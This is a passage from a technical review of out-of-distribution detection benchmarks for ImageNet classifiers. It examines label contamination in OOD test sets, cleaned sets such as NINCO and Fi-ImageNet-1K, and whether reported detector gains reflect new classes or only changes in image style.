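| Large | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Switching to the larger network alone raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by 15 points on SSB-hard and 21 on NINCO, both sets of close classes. The choice between two very different detectors mattered a good deal for the small network but hardly at all for the large one. Irrelevant directions must therefore harm detection less in the larger model, at least on these images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise found that DINOv2 detects OOD images well without tuning, but it also shows cases where the features separate the groups poorly.

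The large model's remaining shortfall, 9% on NINCO and 13% on SSB-hard, could come from missing information or from a poor choice of directions. Barkley and colleagues did not train a probe on the ImageNet features, so their results cannot distinguish the two.

Pretraining can also expose a model to classes that a benchmark treats as unseen. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on its classes. DINOv3 has very probably seen many of the animals in NINCO too. This helps someone who wants to reject black-footed cats, but the original argument still holds for classifiers that have seen only ID data. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes as a useful step, but say it does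 not solve the problem.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method, however much pretraining it uses, can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which OOD data matter. This is because, for any score, there could be OOD data that receive the same range of scores as the ID data. The theorem covers every conceivable kind of OOD data, but users of an animal classifier can reasonably assume that most of what they need to reject will be other animals. The theorem doesn't imply any particular error rate on those.

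The error is therefore "irreducible" only for a given set of features, and even then the linear probe may overstate it. A result from Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that little of the error comes from the images themselves. All eight VLMs they tested in the ordinary way had an FPR@95 of at least 51% on their 655 images. When they gave one model, SigLIP2-g, the correct names of the OOD classes to compare with the images, its FPR@95 was 6.0%. Its features could already separate nearly all of these images from the training classes, but a detector in ordinary use does not have these names.

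## How often close classes are accepted, and how much is label error

An error rate for close classes means little if many of the test images are actually ID, and in several widely used OOD sets more than half are. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, drew 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and checked them for objects from the 1,000 training classes. They counted an image as ID if it contained such an object anywhere, even in the background. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

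The table combines their results with error rates from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L and recorded the best FPR@95 for each set. The last column uses only the sampled images that passed the check.

| Test set | Images showing a training class | Best FPR@95, full set | Best FPR@95, clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species (plants, animals, fungi) | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
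| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

With 400 images, the margin of error is up to 5 percentage points either way. More than half of the images in Places and Species are therefore almost certainly contaminated, while the share in SSB-easy may be slightly under half. In Textures, 25.6% of images are contaminated, slightly less than the 28% that the cleaning removed, presumably because the cleaning also excluded unclear images. Deleting the four Textures categories that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", only lowers the contaminated share to 20.0%.

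### Where the contamination comes from

Some label error is visible in the class lists. Places includes "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and SSB includes "rainbow lorikeet", although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. The fungi in Species largely overlap with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. Incidental contamination occurs when the class is new but the picture also shows an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate under a table knife.

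Software can't reliably filter out either problem using class names. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Removing every OOD class above or below a training class in that tree would still leave "police dog", whose pictures mostly show German shepherds, because it is neither above nor below "German shepherd". Class names also don't mention incidental objects. At least 20% of each of the five audited sets that draw on ImageNet-21K was contaminated.

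Contamination can penalise a classifier for correctly recognising an ImageNet object in an image labelled out-of-distribution. One of the audited pictures shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer predicted "orange" with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but the benchmark counts this as a correct rejection because the model's confidence was below the threshold.

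Contaminated images also distort comparisons between detectors. On a vision transformer, removing them from the Species sample lowered the FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The uncleaned samples therefore understated the performance of the Mahalanobis distance relative to MSP. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained a training class.

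Averaged over the eleven sets in the table, cleaning cut EVA02-L's best FPR@95 by nearly half, from 22.6% to 12.2%. However, the clean samples are small (151 to 383 images), and the best detector sometimes changed.

The same figures show that detectors reject many of the contaminated images. On Species, 43% of the images are clean, and if a detector accepts at least 15.1% of them, they contribute at least 6.5 points of its FPR@95. The 57% that show a training class then contribute at most 33.7 points, so the detector accepts at most about 59% of them. The corresponding limit for Places is about 36%. By comparison, the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet validation images by definition. An object in the background is often too small to produce a high score.

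Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on the application. A user who wants to find every plane would consider it wrong to reject a picture of the sky with a plane in it, while someone sorting pictures by their main subject might want it rejected. An advantage of the audit's strict definition is that nobody has to judge which object is the main one.

### A set without training classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO in response. They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from the Species dataset, and inspected every image themselves, using a vision transformer's top five predictions to remind them what to look for. They removed any image with a visible training-class object and any doubtful case, which left 5,879 images.

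Class names were interpreted cautiously. ImageNet's orangutan class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, which is only the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the first name but not the second, so it was not counted as OOD. The northern elephant seal was accepted as OOD because, unlike ImageNet's sea lions, it has no external ears.

NINCO is a much better basis for measuring errors on close classes, but it isn't a random sample of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for varied, challenging classes, and they note that nobody can sample randomly from everything a classifier might encounter. EVA02-L's FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO therefore applies only to these 64 classes.

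Checking the test images also does not catch every error in a benchmark. Balachandran describes a benchmark that names one of the trained classes as OOD but leaves its images in the data used to fit the detector. The detector then scores the supposedly new class as highly familiar. Contaminated test images inflate the error rate, but this mistake can reverse the scores, so that OOD images rank above ID ones.

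### A duplicate, and a test that nearly everything passes

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found the same photograph in Places and in ImageNet's validation set. The Places copy has "igloo" in its file name. The two files have the same size and alignment, and 72.9% of their colour values are identical. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match, is 51.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of less than one brightness level out of 256. Any detector will give the two files almost the same score, so a benchmark that includes both records an error whether the detector accepts or rejects the photograph, unless the threshold falls between the two scores.

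A single duplicate has no measurable effect on an error rate, and De la Jara and colleagues don't estimate how many duplicates there are. ImageNet also has its own duplicates. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites a study that found the same images in the training and validation sets.

De la Jara and colleagues also tested how visually distinct the traditional far-OOD sets are. They split ImageNet's validation set into a gallery and a test set, each with 25 images per class. For each test image, they used CLIP to find the most similar gallery image and recorded the similarity. They did the same for 5,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN (scene photographs), Places and Textures. The threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet test images also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images, depending on the source.

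If OOD images were as close to the gallery as ID images, 95% would pass. The test therefore separated the two groups no better than chance at this threshold, and did worse than chance for some sources. This is surprising because researchers use these sets as examples of remote classes.

The nearest-neighbour result is weak evidence of contamination. At least 93.7% of the iNaturalist plants passed, but the audit found training classes in only 2.5% of them. The result also doesn't show that CLIP can't distinguish these sets. When De la Jara and colleagues compared the images with the 1,000 class names instead of with gallery images, CLIP's average FPR@95 on the same four sources was 42.7%. Much of the failure therefore comes from the nearest-neighbour score. CLIP's features describe many things besides the class, such as framing, lighting and background, so two pictures of unrelated things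 can have a high overall similarity. De la Jara and colleagues present the test as a check on visual closeness, not as an estimate of how many duplicates exist.

### How SSB-hard grades difficulty

SSB-hard and SSB-easy come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built from a processed version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes. They measured how far each new class $u$ is from the training classes in the WordNet tree. If $d(u,c)$ is the length of the path between $u$ and training class $c$, the total distance is

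$$D(u) = \sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u,c)$$

They ranked the new classes by $D$ and selected 1,000 close ones for the hard set and 1,000 remote ones for the easy set, with 50,000 images each. (The hard set in current use is slightly smaller.)

SSB's grading uses no images and no model, so it can't favour a particular detector. But it sums a new class's distances to all the training classes, while a detector's errors probably depend more on the single closest one. Suppose one new class is 2 steps from one training class and 14 steps from each of the other 999, for a total of 13,988. Another is 12 steps from every training class, for a total of 12,000. SSB would grade the second as harder, although only the first is close to a training class that the model could confuse it with.

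Detection looks only slightly worse on the hard set than on the easy one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports that a ResNet-50 scored with the maximum logit had an AUROC of 80.3% on the easy set and 75.1% on the hard one. EVA02-L's best FPR@95 was 30.0% on the easy set and 33.1% on the hard one.

Contamination seems to have hidden most of the difference. On the clean samples, EVA02-L's rates were 7.3% for the easy set and 24.0% for the hard one, a gap of nearly 17 points instead of 3. Even with only 151 and 208 images, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The WordNet grading therefore predicts difficulty, at least between its two extremes.

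Closeness in meaning does not fully explain the errors, because EVA02-L did worse on clean images from IN1k-OOD (35.7%), whose classes were chosen at random from ImageNet-21K, than on clean images from SSB-hard. One possible reason is that WordNet distance measures difference in meaning, and classes that are far apart in meaning can look alike.

A more accurate classifier usually detects new classes better. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set across several families of networks. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was at least 0.99 on both sets. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining included some of the supposedly new classes, which gave it an advantage.

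Wang, Vaze and Han also tested images that show the training classes in a different style. The maximum logit of this ResNet-50 separated the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 75.1% for the new classes in SSB-hard. A painting of a known animal was therefore more likely to get a low score than a photograph of a new, closely related one.

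### Changing class and appearance in separate steps

A test set that gives all its images the same label can't show how errors grow as classes become closer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference between ID and OOD is a matter of degree. They compare it to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains can be removed from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, measures how far each image is from ImageNet-1K instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

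The measurement uses CLIP, because CLIP places text and images in the same space and text is easy to vary. Long and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that rotates a CLIP feature vector, so that the first half of the rotated vector describes the class and the second half describes the appearance. Each training step uses three texts, for example "a photo of a lynx", "a sketch of a lynx" and "a photo of a teapot". If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the first halves of their rotated vectors, the loss is

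$$L_{\text{sem}} = \text{dist}(a,b) - \text{dist}(a,c) + \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. Minimising it brings the two lynx texts together and moves the teapot away. The second half of the vector needs the opposite, with the two photo texts close together and the sketch far away. (The printed formula for that half subtracts a distance from itself, which must be a misprint.)

After training, Long and colleagues applied the same matrix to images. In each half separately, they measured an image's distance to its tenth-closest ImageNet-1K image, so that one odd neighbour would not determine the result. The distance in the first half is the image's semantic shift, and the distance in the second half is its covariate shift. They divided about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each shift, giving 64 groups.

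The separation works fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly using only the semantic half of the vector, compared with 70.1% using the full vector and 7.3% using only the covariate half. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the covariate half, which should describe only appearance, still contains some information about the class, although Long and colleagues regard 7.3% as very low.

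With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest semantic level. The table shows the change in AUROC per level, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the results. A negative slope means detection got worse as the shift grew.

| Detector | Change per semantic level | Change per covariate level |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | +6.6 points | −2.2 points |
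| MSP | +5.6 points | −2.0 points |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 points | −2.0 points |
| GradNorm | +1.3 points | −0.6 points |

Closeness to the training classes therefore matters much more than appearance for most detectors on these images. The exception is GradNorm, whose results barely depend on closeness. Long and colleagues suggest that it may respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

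ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style, so Long and colleagues also generated images of its classes in 51 styles, such as stained glass and papercut, with 5,000 images for each of the 64 groups. On these images, the Mahalanobis distance gained 2.7 points per semantic level and 2.9 per covariate level, so it was about as sensitive to an unusual style as to an unusual class. GradNorm's gain per semantic level rose to 2.9 points, so the method is not always as insensitive to class as it was on ImageNet-21K.

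IS-OOD shows that detection becomes harder as classes get closer, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from label error. Long and colleagues did not remove images that contain training classes, and such images will usually have a low semantic shift. The level with the lowest shift may therefore contain both a black-footed cat, which a detector should reject, and an "African bush elephant", which it should accept because "African elephant" is an ImageNet class. MSP's AUROC was 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the images with larger shifts. Long and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer labelling problems, but excluding the closest images also removes genuine near-OOD cases. Inspecting images by eye is slower but can distinguish these cases from label errors.

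### Mislabelled images inside ImageNet

Mislabelled images in ImageNet itself are another source of OOD images. Estimates of the share of wrong validation labels range from about 6%, cited by Rozumnyi and colleagues, to about 20%, from a study reviewed in *Flaws of ImageNet*. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and put the share at about 12%. A wrong label doesn't matter for OOD detection if the image shows another of the 1,000 classes, but Volkov and colleagues also report that 3.8% of the images show none of them.

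Seven annotators, recruited and trained for the task, produced the new labels, called ReImageNet. They worked through groups of related classes, studied each class before labelling it, and could consult several models' suggestions. They marked 474 images as "no ImageNet-1k class" and another 2,123 as "uncertain", but did not record what these images showed.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used these 2,597 images as candidates for Fi-ImageNet-1K. For each one, their annotators had five kinds of evidence:

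- a description from GPT-5.4, which could name an ImageNet class or anything else
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the photograph's origin
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the picture
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often substituted for that original label

ImageNet had labelled one candidate image "electric ray", but it shows a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish. The annotators had to compare the image with the similar classes in both of the last two lists before accepting it.

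Two annotators independently labeled each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. They could label an image OOD only if they could name the object specifically and saw no training class anywhere in the picture. If the two agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a third annotator reviewed the image with them, and they labeled it ambiguous unless all three agreed.

| ReImageNet's mark | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
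|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" (474) | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "Uncertain" (2,123) | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total (2,597) | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Trained annotators had marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class, but 42% of those images did show one. By these counts, 655 to 1,635 validation images (1.3% to 3.3%) are OOD, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones are included. Volkov and colleagues report a somewhat higher share, 3.8%.

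The 655 images cover 522 classes, and 58% show animals. The annotators marked 358 (54.7%) as fine-grained, meaning the object is a close sibling of the original label, like the black-footed cat and the lynx. Other examples are a tayra labelled "weasel", a concert tuba labelled "French horn" and a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The remaining 297 include a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a small waterfall labelled "valley". The set therefore tests more than close classes, since many of its images resemble a training class only in material, shape or setting.

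The OOD images come from ImageNet, so they went through the same collection process as the ID images. This makes it harder for a detector to succeed by relying on differences in resolution or photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the OOD and ambiguous images from the validation set and used the remaining 48,365 as ID data.

### The supervised results

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. The table shows the lowest FPR@95 for six of the classifiers.

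| Classifier | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 29.3% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 64.4% |

The lowest acceptance rate for OOD images was 64.4%, achieved by DINOv3-7B with a variant of Mahalanobis++ that subtracts the distance to a single average for all the training images. Another 22 classifiers, with 5 million to 89 million parameters, did no better.

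EVA02-L's error rate is 3.8 times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1K as on NINCO, but for ResNet-50 the ratio is only 1.35. Better networks have cut the error rate by more than 70% on NINCO, compared with 19% on Fi-ImageNet-1K, so recent progress looks greater when measured on NINCO.

Pretraining on the larger set of classes in ImageNet-21K helped a little, lowering the FPR@95 by an average of 4.7 points across seven pairs of otherwise matched networks. More accurate classifiers also tended to have a lower FPR@95, with a correlation of −0.61, which is weaker than on SSB-hard.

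The choice of detector had a fairly small effect. On EVA02-L, MSP accepted 70.5% of the images, energy 67.2% and Mahalanobis++ 65.0%. A few methods that modify the activations or weights did much worse, but no detector came close to the rates on NINCO.

Rozumnyi and colleagues give separate figures for the fine-grained images and the rest of the set, using vision-language models that compare each image only with the ImageNet class names. Averaged over eight models, the FPR@95 was 83.1% for the fine-grained images and 75.6% for the others. Close classes make detection harder, but these models still accepted about three quarters of the other images.

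### How much weight the result can bear

A set of 655 images is small, but large enough for the main comparison. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other test sets, and across the eight classifiers, the FPR@95 typically varied by less than 2 points between subsets. EVA02-L's 65.0% is 16.8 points above its rate on IN1k-OOD, the next hardest set, and 48 points above its rate on NINCO. Those differences are too large to be sampling error, but the 0.6 points between EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B could easily be, so results on this set can't establish which of the two is better. The set also averages little more than one image per class, which is too few to show which classes are hardest.

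The choice of images is a more serious limitation. The people who checked ImageNet's original labels had already mistaken each one for a training class, so typical photographs of the same classes may be much easier. A tayra that looks nothing like a weasel would never have entered the validation set labeled as one. The 65% acceptance rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for all tayras. ImageNet-O has a similar bias, except that a ResNet-50's errors determined which images it contains. Selection by people is fairer to different networks because it doesn't depend on one model's errors.

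ImageNet's training images presumably came through much the same process as its validation images, so some of the training pictures labelled "lynx" probably show black-footed cats. We therefore can't tell from the error rates alone whether a classifier accepts a black-footed cat because it learned from wrong labels or because it lacks the features to tell the two apart. If wrong labels are the cause, correcting them might reduce the error without any change to the detector. Testing this would require retraining a classifier on corrected labels.

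The cleaned sets are probably a better guide to how often classifiers accept the close classes that a user is likely to encounter. EVA02-L accepted 16.9% of the images in NINCO, 24.0% of the clean sample from SSB-hard and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, another set whose makers checked for contamination. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K, accepted 59.4% of NINCO. Some of the difference may arise because EVA02-L's pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, which contains many classes that these tests treat as new. So even when the labels are right, a strong current classifier accepts perhaps one in six to one in four images from close classes, and a standard ResNet-50 accepts more than half.

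Some of these distinctions are also hard for people. Volkov and colleagues describe a sidewinder, a North American snake, that ImageNet had labelled "Saharan horned viper", a species that looks almost the same to a non-expert. They confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A detector has only the image and can't use that kind of evidence. They also note that telling species apart is notoriously difficult even for specialists, and their own annotators were not wildlife specialists.

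The annotators' first judgements give a rough idea of human performance on the 655 images. Before the reverse image searches and joint reviews, ReImageNet's trained annotators had marked 205 (31%) as showing no ImageNet class and 450 (69%) as uncertain. These figures can't be compared directly with an FPR@95, because "uncertain" is neither acceptance nor rejection and nobody measured how often the annotators would have accepted such images at a fixed threshold. But they suggest that most people couldn't confidently reject all 655 from the pixels alone.

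However, mistakes in the new labels can't explain the high error rates. If 5% of the 655 images really showed a training class, a perfect detector would have an FPR@95 of about 5%. For it to reach 65%, roughly two thirds of the labels would have to be wrong, which is unlikely because 980 ambiguous images had already been discarded. SigLIP2-g's low error rate when given the correct OOD names also indicates that the images contain most of the necessary information.

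## Tests that separate the two failures

A detector can do well on a test set without recognising that the classes are new. Most OOD images come from a different source than ImageNet, so they also differ in framing, style and image processing. A detector that responds to those differences will reject many OOD images, but it may also reject a cartoon of a lynx, which is an ImageNet class, and accept an ordinary photograph of a black-footed cat, which is not. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers either build test sets whose images differ from ImageNet in class and little else, or edit images one property at a time.

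### How ImageNet-OOD isolates new classes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, assembled 31,807 images from 637 new classes. All of them come from ImageNet-21K, so they went through the same collection process as the ID images. The hard part was choosing classes that are clearly new. Yang and colleagues removed four kinds of doubtful class:

- Classes above or below a training class in WordNet. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes pictures of ice cream.
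- Everything under "organism". WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones, so it has no link between "herbivore" and "cattle", although pictures of herbivores include cattle.
- Classes that a coarser reading of the training labels would cover. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may really have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably a familiar animal with a new look. To allow for this, they replaced each training class with a broader category, one level below an ancestor it shares with another training class, and dropped the candidates inside it.
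- Classes that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as viola and violin. Nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a training class.

The last rule required manual work. 5,074 candidates remained, and checking each against all 1,000 training classes would have taken over five million comparisons. The researchers therefore compared only classes with the same direct parent in WordNet, such as microwave and coffee maker, which left 13,831 pairs. They also inspected the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet's validation images. They apparently checked the other 30,000 or so images much less thoroughly, so some may still have a training-class object in the background.

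These rules make the labels more reliable but leave out the hardest cases. ImageNet-OOD has no animals, and the rule about coarser categories removes other classes that are close to ImageNet's. The remaining classes are mostly tools, clothing, machines and food. Results on ImageNet-OOD are therefore informative about new kinds of object, but may not hold for new animal species, such as the black-footed cat.

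### New classes and new styles at the same distance

A fair comparison between new classes and new styles has to allow for how unusual the images look. Yang and colleagues measured this with a separate ResNet-50 that had trained without labels on PASS, a collection of photographs meant to replace ImageNet. For each image in ImageNet-OOD and in ImageNet-R, the cartoons and paintings of training classes, they found the distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image. They then divided each set into 100 groups with similar distances and computed the AUROC of each group against ordinary ImageNet images, counting the cartoons as OOD for this purpose. Finally, they fitted a straight line to each set:

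$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

The constant $\alpha$ measures the effect of the choice of set beyond that of visual distance. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. So at a similar visual distance, energy was roughly ten points better at flagging a known class in a new style than at flagging a new class. ViM and ReAct showed the same pattern, but the intervals for MSP overlapped.

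$\alpha$ describes images at distance zero, so comparing it between sets is only reliable if the slopes are similar. But for energy and ViM, the fitted lines also stayed apart over the range of distances in the data. A more serious problem is that distances from a single network may not capture everything that makes a cartoon look different from a photograph.

If a user sets each method's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejects 18% of the ordinary ImageNet images that the classifier labels correctly and 42% of the correctly labelled images in ImageNet-R. Energy rejects 19% and 61%, and ViM rejects 22% and 69%. The three methods are nearly equal on ordinary photographs, but energy and ViM reject many more correctly labelled images than MSP when the style changes.

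Even a mild edit can make some detectors rank an image much lower while the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues took a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with almost 100% confidence. All the detectors ranked it above at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence, so MSP still ranked the picture above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy now ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. This single picture was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often zooming has such a large effect.

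### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no classes, so Yang and colleagues argue that a detector applied to it should do no better or worse than chance. They ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s. On ImageNet-OOD the AUROC stayed close to 50%, but on strongly blurred ImageNet photographs it was above 50%. On noisy photographs and ImageNet-R it was below 50%, meaning that the detectors rated these images as more typical than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two other untrained architectures gave much the same results.

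The random filters in an untrained network still respond to edges and contrast. Blur weakens both and noise adds to them, which changes the activations and therefore the scores.

The argument is more convincing for MSP and energy than for ViM and the nearest-neighbour score. MSP and energy use only the network's output, so with random weights their scores can reflect nothing but pixel statistics. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score also store features of real training images, which provide a reference for what ImageNet looks like even if the network has learned nothing. Detecting blur by comparison with that reference isn't obviously a fault.

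The check can also screen new test sets. If untrained networks can separate an OOD set from ImageNet, the two differ in low-level image statistics, and a good detection result on that set may have little to do with its classes. ImageNet-OOD passes this check, although an untrained network would probably miss subtler differences in framing or subject.

### The gains that nearly disappeared

Yang and colleagues then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC for six of them. In the last column, ImageNet-R replaces the ordinary photographs as the ID set, so a detector should accept the cartoons and reject ImageNet-OOD.

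| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-R as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points, and ASH-B, which discards most of the activations, beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM no longer beats MSP, and ASH-B is slightly behind it. The best of the nine detectors there, a cosine-based score, beats MSP by less than one point. In the last column, every detector is below chance, so a new object typically gets a higher score than a cartoon of a known object.

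To find out why the detectors led on OpenImage-O, Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP. ASH-B gave low scores to pictures containing text, and ViM gave low scores to texture-like pictures, which seemed more common in OpenImage-O. This fits ViM's strong results on Textures with a ResNet-50, since a tendency to reject texture-like pictures helps on any test set that contains many of them.

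OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes, so comparing them can't by itself establish that appearance caused the gains. A separate experiment by Wang, Vaze and Han supports that explanation. They tested a ResNet-50 on the new classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where the maximum logit beat MSP by about 0.1 points on the easy set and by less on the hard one. When they instead used the scores to flag ImageNet-R images as unusual, the maximum logit led by 6.2 points.

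Even the small gain that remained on ImageNet-OOD does not come from rejecting more new objects. Yang and colleagues split the ID images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

MSP scored 86.9% at separating correctly classified images from new classes and 54.7% at separating misclassified images from new classes. The maximum logit scored 86.3% and 61.8%. Weighted by the classifier's accuracy of 76%, the totals are 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit is slightly worse on correctly classified images and gains only because it gives higher scores to misclassified ones. Those images belong to training classes, so this counts as better OOD detection, but it makes the detector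 less useful for catching wrong predictions.

### Later results with stronger models

The finding about vanishing gains dates from 2023 and covers only convolutional networks. Stronger models make fewer errors on ImageNet-OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that EVA02-L reaches a best AUROC of 96.2% on it, compared with 98.8% on OpenImage-O. Some of that improvement may not carry over to other new classes, because EVA02-L's pretraining included the classes of ImageNet-OOD. The figures also cover only the best detector for each set, so they don't show whether complex detectors now have a real advantage over MSP.

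Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, provide a comparison for a large CLIP model. MCM in the table is CLIP's counterpart of MSP.

| Detector | AUROC, OpenImage-O | AUROC, ImageNet-OOD | FPR@95, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 96.6% | 89.7% | 47.4% |
| Maximum logit | 92.5% | 90.7% | 44.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 90.7% | 50.5% |
| ClusterMine | 96.9% | 91.5% | 38.3% |

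The choice among the first three scores still matters much more on OpenImage-O, where they differ by nearly 6 points, than on ImageNet-OOD, where they differ by one point. MCM is clearly the best of the three on OpenImage-O but has the lowest AUROC of the three on ImageNet-OOD.

ClusterMine is a counterexample to the older pattern because it leads MCM by nearly 2 points on ImageNet-OOD but by only 0.3 on OpenImage-O. ClusterMine compares an image with tens of thousands of WordNet words instead of only the 1,000 class names. ImageNet-OOD also takes its classes from WordNet, so the word list probably contains the right name for many test images. The gain probably comes from really recognizing new classes, but it may be smaller for classes that WordNet lacks.

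The larger change since 2023 is in how detectors respond to style. When Adaloglou and colleagues replaced the ID photographs with sketches of the same classes, ClusterMine's average AUROC over six OOD sets fell only from 94.6% to 92.5%. With ImageNet-R as the ID set, the average was 90.8%. The convolutional networks scored below 50% in similar tests. Those tests used different OOD sets, but that can hardly explain a difference of over 40 points. CLIP was trained on captioned images in many styles, so a sketch of a lynx is less unusual relative to its training data.

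Some differences in appearance (covariate shift) may remain in ImageNet-OOD too, because, as Rozumnyi and colleagues point out, its images come from outside the ImageNet-1K pipeline. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids separate OOD sources by dividing ImageNet's own labels into an ID part and an OOD part. Its ImageNet-FS-X test applies the same division to restyled and corrupted versions of ImageNet, so that known and new classes change in appearance together. This suits a model such as CLIP, which needs only a list of ID names, but not an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which would already have trained on the "new" classes.

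### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Some detectors use example OOD images to set their weights. Researchers usually fit these detectors on half of an OOD dataset and test them on the other half, so that they cannot succeed by memorising particular images. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows that such a detector can still learn what is peculiar to that dataset.

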